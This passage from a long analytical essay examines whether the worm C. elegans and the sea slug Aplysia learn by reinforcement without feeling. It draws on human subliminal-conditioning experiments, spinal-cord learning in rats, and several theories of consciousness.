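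Andrews rejects using markers to decide which animals are conscious because the method can only count in an animal's favour. To rule an animal out, researchers would need negative markers, such as having too few neurons, and those assume we already know what consciousness requires. Biologists also keep finding new markers, and tend to downgrade old ones rather than discard them, so an animal that fails today may pass later. In an earlier paper, *All Animals are Conscious*, she argued that the approach almost guarantees a positive answer for any animal researchers choose to study, even a sponge. A sponge has no nervous system, but its larvae avoid light and respond to the surfaces where they might settle, so someone may one day find that they trade one off against the other.

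Andrews concludes that only a secure theory can tell us which animals are conscious. To reach one, she wants researchers to assume that all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ. Markers could help reveal those differences. This is a working assumption, and she does not claim to have proved that worms feel anything. Irvine starts from the opposite assumption about the worm, which she does not claim to have proved either.

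Andrews's case against markers is strongest when researchers use them as a simple checklist. The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* agrees that a marker needs a principled account of which systems it applies to, but suggests that researchers could work one out gradually, using their best theories to correct the markers and the markers to correct the theories. Andrews hasn't abandoned markers altogether. ScienceBlog's *Researchers outline new approach for better understanding animal consciousness* describes an essay in which she, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo recommend a "marker method" for gathering evidence.

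The problem she identifies matters here because the argument about reinforcement has to show that the slug feels nothing. As *Can a marker approach exclude?* points out, we might be able to know for certain when consciousness is present without being able to know when it is absent. Evidence of that kind could undermine the argument by showing that the slug feels something, but it could not show that the slug feels nothing, however much we gathered.

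### Habits that felt and unfelt rewards could train

Brown and Birch try to judge the worm by its mechanisms instead of by assumption. In their account, the worm makes trade-offs by adding up attractive and aversive signals, often in a single neuron. They find no sign that it represents the food itself, the world around it or its own condition. They think a trade-off is better evidence of sentience when the animal uses memory, combines several senses and represents things at a distance, and that the worm's trade-offs have none of the features they consider relevant. Even so, they say it would be wrong to abandon a test only because the worm passes it, since nobody can yet rule out that the worm is sentient.

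They also list seven mechanisms that could produce trade-offs, four of which involve sentience. Two of the seven concern reinforcement. An animal might have "affectively learned habits", trained by past pleasant or unpleasant experiences, or "unconsciously learned habits", trained by a reward signal it never felt.

If the stimulation felt good to the rewarded slugs, their more frequent biting would be an affectively learned habit, and if it felt like nothing, an unconsciously learned one. Either mechanism would explain the extra bites, the lack of them in the yoked slugs and the change in B51, so we can't tell from these results which one the slug has.

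The contrast also means that an experiment on this question would have to examine the slug during training. Brown and Birch note that an animal that learned a habit through feeling need not feel anything when it later acts on it. A trained slug that bit automatically would therefore not be evidence of unfelt reinforcement, because pleasure might have reinforced the biting the day before.

Brown and Birch suggest tests that might help. In people, pain captures attention and makes other tasks harder, such as telling a high tone from a low one. Current pain might also affect decisions more than remembered pain does. If so, bees might need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose that feeder from memory. A similar experiment with *Aplysia* could compare how the slug responds during a shock with how it responds to a cue it has learned to associate with shocks. But a difference would not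 prove that the slug felt the shock, since an unfelt signal could also be stronger while the shock lasts.

Their list shows that reinforcement by an unfelt signal is a coherent hypothesis, but not that any animal learns this way. They note that researchers still disagree about whether unconscious affective states are possible and have no reliable way to distinguish them from conscious ones. Evidence from humans could help, because humans can report what they feel.

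### Does Aplysia strengthen the argument?

To show that reinforcement needs no feeling, we need one animal that both learns by reinforcement and feels nothing. It is easier to believe that *C. elegans* feels nothing, but whether it learns from consequences is in doubt. *Aplysia* clearly learns from consequences, but the case that it feels nothing is weaker. Combining the two animals makes the argument look stronger than it is, because each supports the premise that is weaker for the other.

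Irvine's and Zalucki's reasons for doubting that the worm is conscious do not easily apply to the slug. The slug has more than 60 times as many neurons, and there is no complete map of its circuits, so a sceptic cannot trace the whole circuit for a choice and ask where feeling would fit. Its conditioned fear is also more like a general bad state than anything researchers have shown in the worm.

This isn't good evidence that the slug feels, either, since its fear may be only a set of separately altered responses. Octopuses are also molluscs, and according to Faunalytics the British review found very strong evidence of sentience in them, but their large brains evolved long after their lineage split from that of slugs. *Aplysia* is a much better example of reinforcement than the worm, but there is more doubt about whether its reinforcement is unfelt.

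Two kinds of evidence would support the claim that the same animal learns by reinforcement and lacks feeling. If worms learned to bend one way for a reward and yoked worms did not, that would be clear operant conditioning in the worm, which is easier to believe unfeeling than the slug. Without that result, researchers would need independent evidence that the slug lacks something that feeling requires.

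### What can one conclude?

Someone who already has good reason to believe that these animals feel nothing, such as a theory that feeling requires a cortex or a model of the body in space, can conclude that reinforcement occurs without feeling. They must then defend that theory without using the worm or the slug as evidence. They must also explain why rewards and punishments so often feel like something to humans if learning does not need the feeling. The feeling might serve another purpose, such as planning or choosing between very different goods, or it might come from processing that accompanies learning in large brains.

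At the other extreme, both animals may have some minimal feeling. In *What if all animals are sentient?*, Reber treats the sentience of all animals as a consequence of his Cellular Basis of Consciousness model. The worm and the slug would then not be examples of reinforcement without feeling. But if the reason for granting them feeling is that reinforcement suffices for it, the same reasoning applies to much simpler systems. The isolated B51 neuron also changes when dopamine follows its activity, and Irvine notes that a rat's spinal cord can support simple avoidance learning when signals of harm reach nothing else. A defender has to grant feeling to the neuron and the cord, or explain what a whole animal adds. They must also show that a conscious animal's experience has valence. A post on *The conscious nematode* says that even certainty that worms are conscious would raise its writer's estimate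 of their sentience only somewhat, since an experience need not feel good or bad.

A third position, which Prinz could take, is that reinforcement needs valence but valence need not be felt, so the slug is not a counterexample. But finding valence in an animal would then no longer show that anything is pleasant or unpleasant for it, which is often the reason people look for valence. Anyone who holds this position must also explain what makes a state positive or negative beyond its effect on later behaviour, because otherwise the neuron in the dish has valence too.

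The last option is to give no verdict on whether the animals feel. This is the most defensible position on the evidence from the animals alone, because the experiments establish learning and much of its mechanism, but any claim about feeling needs support from elsewhere. Someone who takes this position can still reasonably think that a worm with 302 neurons probably feels nothing, and be less sure about the slug. But they cannot use either animal as a proven case of unfelt reinforcement. They can claim only that if the slug feels nothing, reinforcement is not sufficient for feeling.

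## Can humans and other mammals learn from reward and punishment without feeling?

People, unlike worms and slugs, can report what they felt during an experiment. If someone learned from a reward that they never felt, reinforcement would not require feeling in humans. Most experiments on unconscious learning hid something other than the reward, so they do not test this directly.

Suppose a certain spice disagrees with a man, and he gradually stops ordering dishes that contain it. He may have had stomach aches but never noticed the taste of the spice, in which case he learned without being aware of the cue. He may have noticed both the taste and the aches but not connected them, in which case he learned without being aware of the relation. Or the spice may have led him to avoid it without causing an ache or any other bad feeling. Only in this third case would he have learned from an unfelt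 punishment, which is the kind of learning that the argument about the worm and the slug depends on.

### Blinking at a tone

A puff of air to the eye makes a person blink. If a tone regularly comes just before the puff, the person starts to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, while in trace conditioning a short silence separates the two. *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning*, a 2023 study, reports that in rabbits, rats and several other mammals the memory formed in delay conditioning lies in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

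In 1998 the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire tested whether people have to know that the tone predicts the puff of air to learn to blink at the tone. Healthy volunteers learned in delay conditioning, where the tone and puff overlap, whether or not they had noticed the relation. Only those who had noticed it learned in trace conditioning, where a gap separates the tone from the puff. Patients with amnesia learned only in delay conditioning. *In the Blink of an Eye*, a later study of fear and awareness, gives the usual explanation, which is that the cerebellum can link a tone and a puff that overlap, but working memory has to bridge a gap.

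The psychologists Peter Lovibond and David Shanks disputed the result for delay conditioning, and several researchers argue that nobody has proved unconscious conditioning with either procedure. In a later experiment, pictures from one task predicted air puffs that seemed to belong to a different task. Many people missed the relation and did not learn to blink at the right pictures, although they paid attention to the pictures over many trials. When the experimenters told people about the relation, learned blinking increased sharply. However, people can blink on purpose in a way that looks conditioned, so some of the increase may have been deliberate.

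Whoever is right, the participants heard the tone and felt the puff, so these experiments test only whether people can learn without being aware of the relation between the two. They also involve classical rather than operant conditioning. If Clark and Squire are right, the slug could learn to associate a touch with a shock without knowing that one precedes the other, but it might still feel the shock.

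### Choosing by symbols that nobody sees

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, studied learning from the consequences of choices. They showed 20 people abstract symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds, masking each symbol with a patterned image before and after it. On each trial, the person chose between a safe response and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and changed nothing after a third. Since nobody could see the symbols, the researchers told people to follow their intuition.

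By the end, people chose correctly 63 per cent of the time and had won £7.50 on average. They also liked the winning symbols better than the losing ones when they saw them unmasked. In a separate test, they judged whether two masked symbols were the same or different and were right 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large sums.

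Pessiglione and colleagues hid the cue but showed people what they had won or lost after each choice. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, matched the prediction errors of a simple learning model, which the researchers calculated from those visible outcomes. Even taken at face value, the result is evidence only of learning without awareness of the cue.

Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found learning from hidden cues, but only when people were attending to the place where the cue appeared. But Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, ran a stricter test. They adjusted the display time to each person, checked awareness on every trial, and found evidence that no learning took place. Skora, Livermore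 and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, then ran a preregistered replication of the 2008 experiment with its original design. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this attempt as failed in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, compared visible symbols with symbols hidden by masking in the same people. The average score for telling a winning symbol from a losing one was 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones, where 0 means people could not tell them apart. The results for masked symbols were about 17 times more likely if people had learned nothing than if they had learned as much as the researchers expected from earlier work with visible symbols. The conclusion would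 also have held if the researchers had expected the smaller effect that Pessiglione's results suggest.

Skora and colleagues then masked symbols that people had already learned about in plain view, and people could no longer respond to them correctly. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) found that long practice did not help either. They trained people for 400 trials, until visible symbols triggered habitual responses even when those responses had become wrong. Masked symbols triggered neither the habit nor the correct response.

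Skora and colleagues take such results as support for the view that consciousness may be necessary for behaviour that requires selecting an action. But a mask also reduces how much information about the symbol reaches the brain. If people cannot use a masked symbol they already know, the cause may be this loss of information rather than their lack of awareness.

An experiment with 211 people avoided this problem by hiding a rule instead of a symbol. People memorised strings of letters and received rewards only for strings that followed one of two complicated rules. Later they picked new strings that followed the rewarded rule about 53 per cent of the time, even when they said they were relying on intuition and did not know the rule. This suggests they learned the link between rule and reward without being aware of it, though the effect was small and disappeared when they said they were guessing.

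The failed replications do not show that the slug must be conscious to learn from consequences. Skora's participants had to use a cue to choose an action, while the slug in the biting experiment had no cue and only had to bite more often.

### Rewards that people cannot feel

Very few experiments have hidden the reward itself. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, an article on fish pain, describes one in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they could not feel them. Their pressing still depended on the drug, which makes this the closest human case to reinforcement by an unfelt reward.

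The experimenters had told people what to do, so the morphine affected how they performed a task they already knew. It is unclear whether an unfelt dose could teach someone a new action. The report also does not rule out a faint pleasure, because a person who cannot tell that they have received a drug may still feel slightly better without noticing the change or connecting it with the drug.

The same article describes people who squeezed a handgrip harder after a hidden picture of a large sum of money than after one of a small sum. The picture represented the amount they could win, so it was a cue rather than a reward.

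*How Does Awareness Modulate Goal-Directed and Stimulus-Driven Shifts of Attention* came closer by pairing symbols with masked pictures of coins, then testing whether the symbols slowed people's responses in a later task. Everyone reported seeing only the mask during the pairing, but in a check afterwards people detected 59 per cent of the masked coins and wrongly reported a coin on about 17 per cent of the trials without one. The researchers judged the 59 per cent no better than chance, but the gap between the two figures suggests that some people could see the coins, at least once they knew what to look for. The experiment also measured attention to symbols, not whether people repeated an action because of its consequence.

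### Training a severed spinal cord

If a surgeon cuts through a rat's spinal cord at chest level, signals from the hind legs no longer reach the brain, but the cord below the cut still produces reflexes. James Grau's laboratory in Texas has trained this isolated part of the cord. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes the method. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and a wire taped to one paw. When the leg drops, the wire touches salt water and completes a circuit that shocks a leg muscle. The shock bends the leg, which lifts the wire out of the water and ends the shock. A second, yoked rat gets the same shocks regardless of its own leg's position.

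Earlier researchers had found that the trained leg spent less time in the water than the yoked one, but critics showed that this could happen without learning. Imagine two mechanical legs that jerk up when shocked and then slowly sink. The trained leg gets a shock as soon as it touches the water, so it always comes straight out. If the yoked leg sinks first, it stays in the water until the trained leg sinks too. (The same objection does not explain the slug's extra bites, because experimenters counted those after the stimulation had stopped.)

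Grau's group therefore measured how long the leg stayed up each time, calculated for each minute of training:

average time up = (60 seconds − time in the water) ÷ (number of times the leg bent + 1)

For example, a leg that bends 24 times and spends 5 seconds in the water stays up for an average of 55 ÷ 25 = 2.2 seconds. If it later bends only 4 times and spends 1 second in the water, the average rises to 59 ÷ 5 = 11.8 seconds. The average for a mechanical leg would not rise like this. Over half an hour of training, the trained rats kept the leg up for longer and longer, while the yoked rats did not.

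Uncontrollable shock also impaired later learning. When the researchers gave both groups shocks that depended on leg position, the previously trained rats learned faster than untrained ones, but the yoked rats failed to learn, even though they bent the leg more often than any other group. Six minutes of uncontrollable shock, about 180 brief pulses, blocked learning for up to 48 hours. Shocks to the other leg or the tail had the same effect, so muscle fatigue doesn't explain the failure. Giving the rats controllable shock first prevented the impairment.

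Psychologists call a similar failure in intact animals learned helplessness. Because the spinal cord can show this pattern of behaviour without the brain's involvement, the pattern alone is poor evidence that an animal feels despair.

Delaying the start of the shock by a tenth of a second prevented the cord from learning, but delaying its end did not, so the cord was not learning to escape the shock. Grau and colleagues suggest a simple explanation in which signals about the leg's position act like the tone in eyeblink conditioning. The shock always arrives when the leg reaches a certain position, so that position comes to trigger bending. This would be classical conditioning inside the cord, although the training procedure is operant.

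Some of the lasting change produced by spinal learning may occur outside the cord. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, report that the leg stayed bent after training even when researchers removed the part of the cord needed for learning. The lasting change was at the junction between nerve and muscle. Cutting the nerve before training prevented learning, so the leg needed the cord to acquire the response.

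### Does the severed cord feel anything?

Grau and colleagues write that the rats perceive no pain, because the fibres that carry sensation to the brain are cut. This is good evidence that the brain feels no pain from below the cut, but it doesn't show whether the isolated cord does. People with a complete spinal cord injury at chest level also report no sensation from below the waist, but the brain produces those reports, and it no longer receives the signals. If the isolated cord felt pain, it would have no way to report it. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued that the spinal cord of a decapitated frog was conscious, because the frog still wiped acid off its skin in a way that seemed purposeful.

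Few scientists would now agree with Pflüger, and with good reason. Nothing except the cord's behavior suggests that it contains a second subject, and its learning seems to need only a link between leg position and bending. Still, people infer that the cord lacks feeling partly because a small, isolated piece of nervous tissue seems too simple to feel. That is also the main reason they give for denying that the worm feels, so the cord is not fully independent evidence that learning can occur without feeling.

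Even so, the severed cord is a better counterexample than the worm or the slug to the claim that reinforcement always brings feeling. The cord clearly changes its behaviour because of a consequence, and it is easier to believe that a severed cord feels nothing than that a whole animal does. Anyone who accepts that the cord learns without feeling can no longer argue, as Panksepp's view allows, that the slug must feel something simply because it learns by reinforcement. But the cord gives no reason to think that the slug feels nothing, because a rat's feelings may depend on the brain, which the cord is cut off from, while an intact slug still has all its ganglia.

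Someone who thinks reinforcement requires feeling could also narrow the claim to learning more flexible than the spinal cord's, so that the cord would not be a counterexample. Grau and colleagues do not call the cord's learning operant in the strict sense, because experimenters cannot use the same shock to train both bending and straightening, or use a variety of rewards to train the same movement. The shock already makes the leg bend, and training extends that reflex. The slug's bites were spontaneous rather than reactions to the reward pulses, so its learning looks less like an extended reflex.

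## What do theories of consciousness say about the two animals?

Judging whether the worm or the slug feels anything requires a theory of consciousness. Some theories give only a sufficient condition for consciousness, so an animal that fails to meet it may still be conscious. Others give a necessary condition, which an animal must meet to feel anything. Only a necessary condition can support the claim that *C. elegans* and *Aplysia* learn without feeling.

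### Unlimited associative learning

The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka borrowed their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree that something is alive if it keeps a boundary, metabolises, stores information, grows and reproduces. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single ability that requires all of these, and chose the ability to pass on an open-ended variety of inherited forms. Ginsburg and Jablonka looked for an equivalent ability for consciousness.

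Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list eight hallmarks that they think are together enough for consciousness in a living thing. These include combining features into whole objects, selective attention, flexible evaluation and telling oneself apart from the world. They argue that what they call unlimited associative learning, a kind of learning with five features, requires all eight hallmarks.

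| Feature | *C. elegans* | *Aplysia* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning about a combination of cues, as distinct from its parts | Not shown | No known test |
| Learning about a cue that triggered no response before | Doubtful | Disputed |
| Using a learned cue to train a further cue (second-order conditioning) | Not shown | Reported for the gill reflex |
| Learning across a gap between cue and outcome (trace conditioning) | Failed when tested | Little or none in the gill reflex |
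| Quickly changing the value of a cue or action | Partly shown | Little tested |

Suppose odour A and odour B each signal a shock, but together they signal sugar. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, an animal adds up the strengths of the cues present, so it should expect the two odours together to be worse than either alone. To solve the problem, an animal must treat the combination as different from its parts. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) reports that nobody has shown this in *C. elegans*, which seems to learn about each part separately.

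They exclude *Aplysia* because it can only strengthen or weaken links between stimuli that already trigger reflexes. That describes the touch on the siphon well, but it describes conditioned fear less well, because the shrimp extract changed how strongly slugs responded to other stimuli. Most of the cues used to train the worm already attracted or repelled it. The pheromones that Dal Bello and colleagues used come closest to a neutral cue, since worms that had not been exposed to them at high levels neither approached nor avoided them. But worms naturally use these pheromones to signal to each other, so they are not arbitrary cues.

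Second-order conditioning is probably the slug's best result. Hawkins, Greene and Kandel reported it in 1998 for the gill-withdrawal reflex in a dissected preparation. Birch and colleagues also cite an experiment that showed it with tastes in a pond snail, *Lymnaea*. For the worm, the review *The conscious nematode*, by Diego Becerra, Andrea Calixto and Patricio Orio, counts the blocking experiment as second-order learning. This is a mistake, or at least a very loose use of the term, because in blocking the familiar cue reduces learning about the new one instead of reinforcing it.

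Both animals learn poorly when there is a gap between cue and outcome. In work at MIT in 2014, worms learned only when the two overlapped. Nishijima and Maruyama's worms learned when salt came straight after a smell, but not when the stimuli were two minutes apart. Even the successful result is hard to interpret, because a smell can linger and overlap with the salt. Birch and colleagues raise the same doubt about trace conditioning in insects. In *Aplysia*, the gill reflex shows little or no learning when the touch begins a second or more before the shock.

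As for changing values, a worm that spends 15 minutes or more in salt without food switches from approaching salt to strongly avoiding it, and recovers within five minutes of leaving. The switch depends on changes in how sensitive three sensory neurons are, so the worm may be sensing the salt differently rather than revaluing it. *The conscious nematode* concedes that nobody has shown lasting reversal learning in the worm, where a cue that meant food comes to mean danger, or vice versa. *Aplysia*'s relatives can stop responding to a food they repeatedly fail to swallow, which is a change of value in one direction.

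Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) now say in *Consciousness* that unlimited learning implies goal-directed behaviour, in which an animal represents the result of its action and represents that result as a goal. This gives more weight to the test in which a reward is made worthless. Neither the worm nor the slug has passed that test.

Ginsburg and Jablonka conclude that both animals probably lack unlimited associative learning, though Birch and colleagues call this conclusion "very tentative" for invertebrates such as gastropods, the group that includes slugs and snails. The 2016 paper suggests that the land gastropods *Helix* and *Limax* might have it. Experimenters would need to show that *Aplysia* has the whole set of abilities to change the conclusion about it, ideally using new, combined cues and a time gap in the same experiment. Birch and colleagues knew of no such combined test even in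 rats or bees.

If the slug failed to show unlimited learning, that would not mean it feels nothing, because Jablonka and Ginsburg treat such learning only as a sufficient sign of consciousness. They give human babies as an example of consciousness without the behaviour. A newborn can feel hunger before it can learn in this way, because it already has a brain that evolved to do so. But they also write that before such learning evolved, the world contained no integrated patterns that an animal could feel or perceive. This stronger claim would rule out consciousness in any animal whose ancestors never had the ability. The argument from the eight hallmarks does not support it, because the hallmarks could be sufficient for consciousness without being necessary.

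Researchers also disagree about whether passing the test would show anything. *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) discusses an octopus that learned from shocks to leave a red ball alone but kept approaching white ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka's side counted this as learning about a combination of colour and shape. The critics reply that a simple circuit carrying signals in one direction can explain it, so the learning needs no feeling. They would presumably say the same of a slug that learned this discrimination.

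Evidence from people could help to settle which kinds of learning need consciousness. Birch and colleagues predict that people can form simple associations with a stimulus they never consciously see, but cannot perform any of the five kinds of learning on it. Clark and Squire's eyeblink results look similar, although they concern awareness of the relation between tone and puff, because people heard the tone. Skora's experiments fit the theory less well, because people failed to learn even simple choices from masked symbols. Consciousness may therefore be needed for learning much simpler than unlimited associative learning, unless the mask removed too much information.

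### A model of the body in space

Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argue that an integrated model of the world, centred on the animal's own position, is sufficient for subjective experience. They argue that vertebrates use such a model to distinguish their own movement from movement in the world. Any animal that steers by sight has to make this distinction, because when it turns its head, the scene sweeps across its eyes much as it would if the world had moved. Their argument builds on Merker's theory, which locates the model below the cortex. Insect brains have structures with a similar function, so Barron and Klein think that insects are conscious.

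They exclude *C. elegans* because they think it responds only to what it currently senses in its surroundings or its own body. A hungry worm moves about more, at random, instead of heading back to where it found food.

The maze experiment seems to contradict this, but a brief bias in turning could explain its result. The fruit fly larva may be a harder case for the theory. *The conscious nematode* points out that the larva searches for food with much the same pattern of runs and turns as the worm. If random searching is evidence against consciousness in the worm, it should also be evidence against consciousness in the larva, and a fly would then become conscious only later in its development. That is possible, but it needs separate evidence.

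Klein and Barron (2025) give another reason for excluding the worm in *Phenomenal interface theory*. They describe a foraging bee that has to balance nectar, pollen, danger and the energy it needs to get home. The value of each option changes with the bee's hunger and the needs of the hive, and the reward comes only when the bee returns. They argue that the bee must translate what it senses, needs and remembers into a common framework, then estimate what each possible action would bring. They call the mechanism that does this a phenomenal interface. They think the worm's separate drives run in parallel and inhibit each other without any such translation. This fits the evidence that the worm's choices between avoiding harm and reaching food use several circuits that share only some signals.

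Klein and Barron do not discuss *Aplysia*, but their criterion can be applied to it. The slug aims its siphon towards a disturbance, which requires information about where something touched its body, but not a model of its surroundings. The feeding network of *Pleurobranchaea* comes closer to a common framework because it combines hunger, taste and memory, but it seems to combine them into a single level of excitation. Klein and Barron doubt that one number can represent needs as different as food and safety. *Aplysia* probably fails the criterion on present evidence, though the learning experiments were not designed to test for a spatial model.

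A good test would be to move a worm or slug sideways while it was heading for a place where it had fed, with any chemical gradient or trail removed. If it corrected its course and went straight there, it would have something like the required model. To satisfy the 2025 version, it would also have to weigh several needs in a way that separate, competing drives could not explain.

Even if neither animal could do this, we could conclude that they feel nothing only if the spatial model were necessary for experience. The 2016 paper calls the model sufficient, and Klein and Barron begin their later paper by assuming that certain structures are sufficient. Zalucki and colleagues read the earlier theory as also giving a necessary condition. Klein and Barron exclude the worm, which makes sense only if they accept something close to that reading.

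### Feinberg and Mallatt on operant learning

The physician Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt think consciousness appeared between 560 and 520 million years ago, as brains became more complex. According to *The conscious nematode*, they look for many neurons of many types with connections in both directions, elaborate sense organs that map the world or the body, and neuromodulators that signal good and bad. For affective consciousness, the capacity for feelings, they also give weight to operant learning.

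The worm does poorly by these standards. It has few neurons and no detailed map of its surroundings, and its operant learning is uncertain without a yoked control. Mallatt and his colleagues compare its search for bacteria with the circling movements of a growing plant, which also persist and serve a goal without an inner picture of that goal. Evidence that worms can learn to bend whichever way brings a reward would remove the doubt about operant learning, but not the objections based on the worm's anatomy.

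The evidence on *Aplysia* is mixed. Its operant learning is well supported, and its neuromodulators take part in learning from both shock and food. But the operant learning involves biting, which slugs already do, and the slug has far fewer neurons than a fruit fly. Feinberg and Mallatt list "at least" vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the molluscan group that includes octopuses) as conscious. They don't list gastropods such as *Aplysia*, but "at least" does not rule them out.

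It is unclear what would put the slug on the list. A slug that learned to turn left for food, then learned to turn right when the rule changed, would meet the behavioural standard much better. The anatomical standard has no clear threshold because, as Becerra and colleagues complain, Feinberg and Mallatt offer a checklist without specifying how many neurons are enough.

### Feelings from the brainstem

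Panksepp and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms treat feeling as more basic than thought. Panksepp traced basic emotions to circuits deep below the cortex, partly because mammals will work to switch electrical stimulation of some of these circuits on or off. Solms traces consciousness to the upper brainstem, which helps keep conditions in the body, such as temperature, salt and energy, within safe limits. In his view, a feeling such as thirst reflects how far a need is from being met, and guides the animal when it has no ready-made response.

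If consciousness requires a brainstem, neither animal is conscious, because neither has one, and no experiment on their behaviour could change that. But Merker's theory also began with the vertebrate brain, and Klein and Barron extended it to insects by asking what the relevant structures do. One can extend Panksepp's and Solms's theories in the same way, and whether the two animals qualify then depends on how one describes the brainstem's function.

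If feeling's only job is to register bodily needs and reinforce whatever meets them, the worm's response to hunger does that job. The slug even passes a version of Panksepp's test, since it bites more when each bite triggers a signal that imitates food. But the circuits Panksepp stimulated also produced emotional behaviour. The job description is also so broad that a thermostat meets half of it, which again raises the liberalism objection that the theory counts too many things as conscious.

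If the function of affect is instead to settle conflicts between needs when no fixed response will do, the worm's several local circuits look inadequate, while the slug's case stays open. The slug would be a better candidate if hunger weakened all its learned defences together in the presence of shrimp extract. The equivalent in the worm would be a state, such as sickness, that changed its responses to food, touch and shock together in ways that suited unfamiliar situations. Nobody can apply either test until affect-first theorists say which description of affect's function they mean.

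### Theories built on the cortex

Most theories of human consciousness rely on the cortex, explicitly or implicitly, and Klein and Barron say that such theories obviously cannot extend to invertebrates. If feeling requires a cortex, the worm and the slug feel nothing, and no new fact about how they learn would change that.

Some of these theories could still apply to other kinds of brain. In global workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when a network of long-range neurons makes it available to perception, memory, evaluation and action at once. In humans, that network lies largely in the cortex. Its sign is ignition, a sudden, all-or-nothing spread of activity. Researchers have found similar activity in carrion crows, which lack the layered cortex of mammals, when something a crow saw entered its working memory. *The conscious nematode* reports that nobody has seen ignition in *C.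 elegans*. Researchers could look for it, since they can film much of the worm's nervous system at once. They would have to find activity that spread suddenly and made one stimulus available to many kinds of behaviour, not just a burst of activity during a turn. Nobody can yet record from enough of the nervous system of *Aplysia* to search properly.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers draws a different conclusion from the same theory. He argues that if the theory fully explains human consciousness, there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious. On his view, it would be a mistake to say either that the slug feels the shock or that it does not.

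Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, propose a necessary condition for subjective experience that does not mention the cortex. They hold that a brain must be aware of its own processing of a stimulus, and that this requires a hierarchy of forward models, which are circuits that predict what the brain's sensory processing will do next.

A signal about the worm's own movement reaches its AIY neurons, which respond to temperature differently depending on how the worm is moving. This resembles the first step and could help the worm discount changes that it causes itself, but it is far from a circuit that monitors and predicts other sensory circuits. To overturn the worm's exclusion, researchers would have to find such a circuit and show that disturbing it changed how the worm used a stimulus. The better-known circuits of *Aplysia* show no such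 hierarchy either, but most of its nervous system is unmapped, so its exclusion is less certain.

### The hallmarks found in the worm

Becerra, Calixto and Orio make the most detailed case for taking worm consciousness seriously. They reviewed the evidence for hallmarks of consciousness drawn from several theories, with these results.

| Hallmark | Found in *C. elegans*? |
| --- | --- |
| Distinct global states | Yes |
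| Binding and integration | Yes |
| Flexible evaluation | Perhaps |
| A body and a sense of self | Perhaps |
| Representing things in the world | Not known |
| Selective attention | Not known |

There is good evidence that the worm has global states. During sleep, about three quarters of the neurons that are active in a waking worm fall silent, and the worm responds more slowly to harm. But a change in overall activity does not show that either state involves experience. Some of the worm's neurons respond to several senses, which bears on whether it integrates information. The answer also depends on integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity called phi. Phi is above zero when a system's parts, through feedback, produce information that they do not contain separately.

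Nobody has calculated phi for the whole worm. If each of its 302 neurons were simply on or off, the nervous system would have 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. One team instead reduced 277 neurons to a network of six nodes with identical simulated neurons and calculated a substitute for phi, which was above zero. The theory predicts this for a network with feedback, but the model is greatly simplified. The theory would probably count *Aplysia* as conscious too, along with many other systems that contain feedback, so a positive value does little to distinguish animals that feel from things that most people think don't feel.

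The two "perhaps" entries are stronger than the evidence supports. The entry for flexible evaluation relies partly on the blocking experiment, and the review says there is no evidence of emotional reactions or lasting changes in the value of stimuli. (It does not discuss the shock experiments of Tee and colleagues, which appeared in the same year.) The evidence for a sense of self includes pheromones that worms use to recognise one another, but worms also respond to pheromones from dead worms, and a worm can recognise another by a chemical without having any idea of itself.

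The inference from hallmarks to consciousness has a larger gap. Birch and colleagues claim that having all eight of their hallmarks is enough for consciousness. A worm has two, possibly four, and there is no agreed way to interpret a partial set. Becerra and his co-authors reply that theories based on attention, memory and representation may be too strict, because an animal could have raw experience without using it for anything complex. They mention the idea that a simple nervous system might experience only a kind of background noise. But constant noise would feel neither good nor bad, so even if worms experienced it, it would not make their learning a case of felt reward or punishment.

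The theories do suggest useful experiments. Researchers could test whether measures of integration fall when the worm sleeps or is anaesthetised, as they do in people. They could also repeat the trace-conditioning tests with harmful bacteria, which matter more to a worm than many laboratory stimuli. If the worm learned the association, that would strengthen the case that it can keep track of something no longer present. The main texts on these theories contain no comparable survey of *Aplysia*, although its operant learning and conditioned fear give it a better claim to consciousness than the worm on several points.

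### The same slug, different verdicts

Feinberg and Mallatt count it as some evidence of feeling when a slug bites more often after a reward. Ginsburg and Jablonka count it as limited learning, and on a strictly cortex-based theory it is irrelevant to whether the slug feels anything. These theorists can agree about how many times each slug bit and what changed in B51 but still disagree about whether such facts are evidence of feeling.

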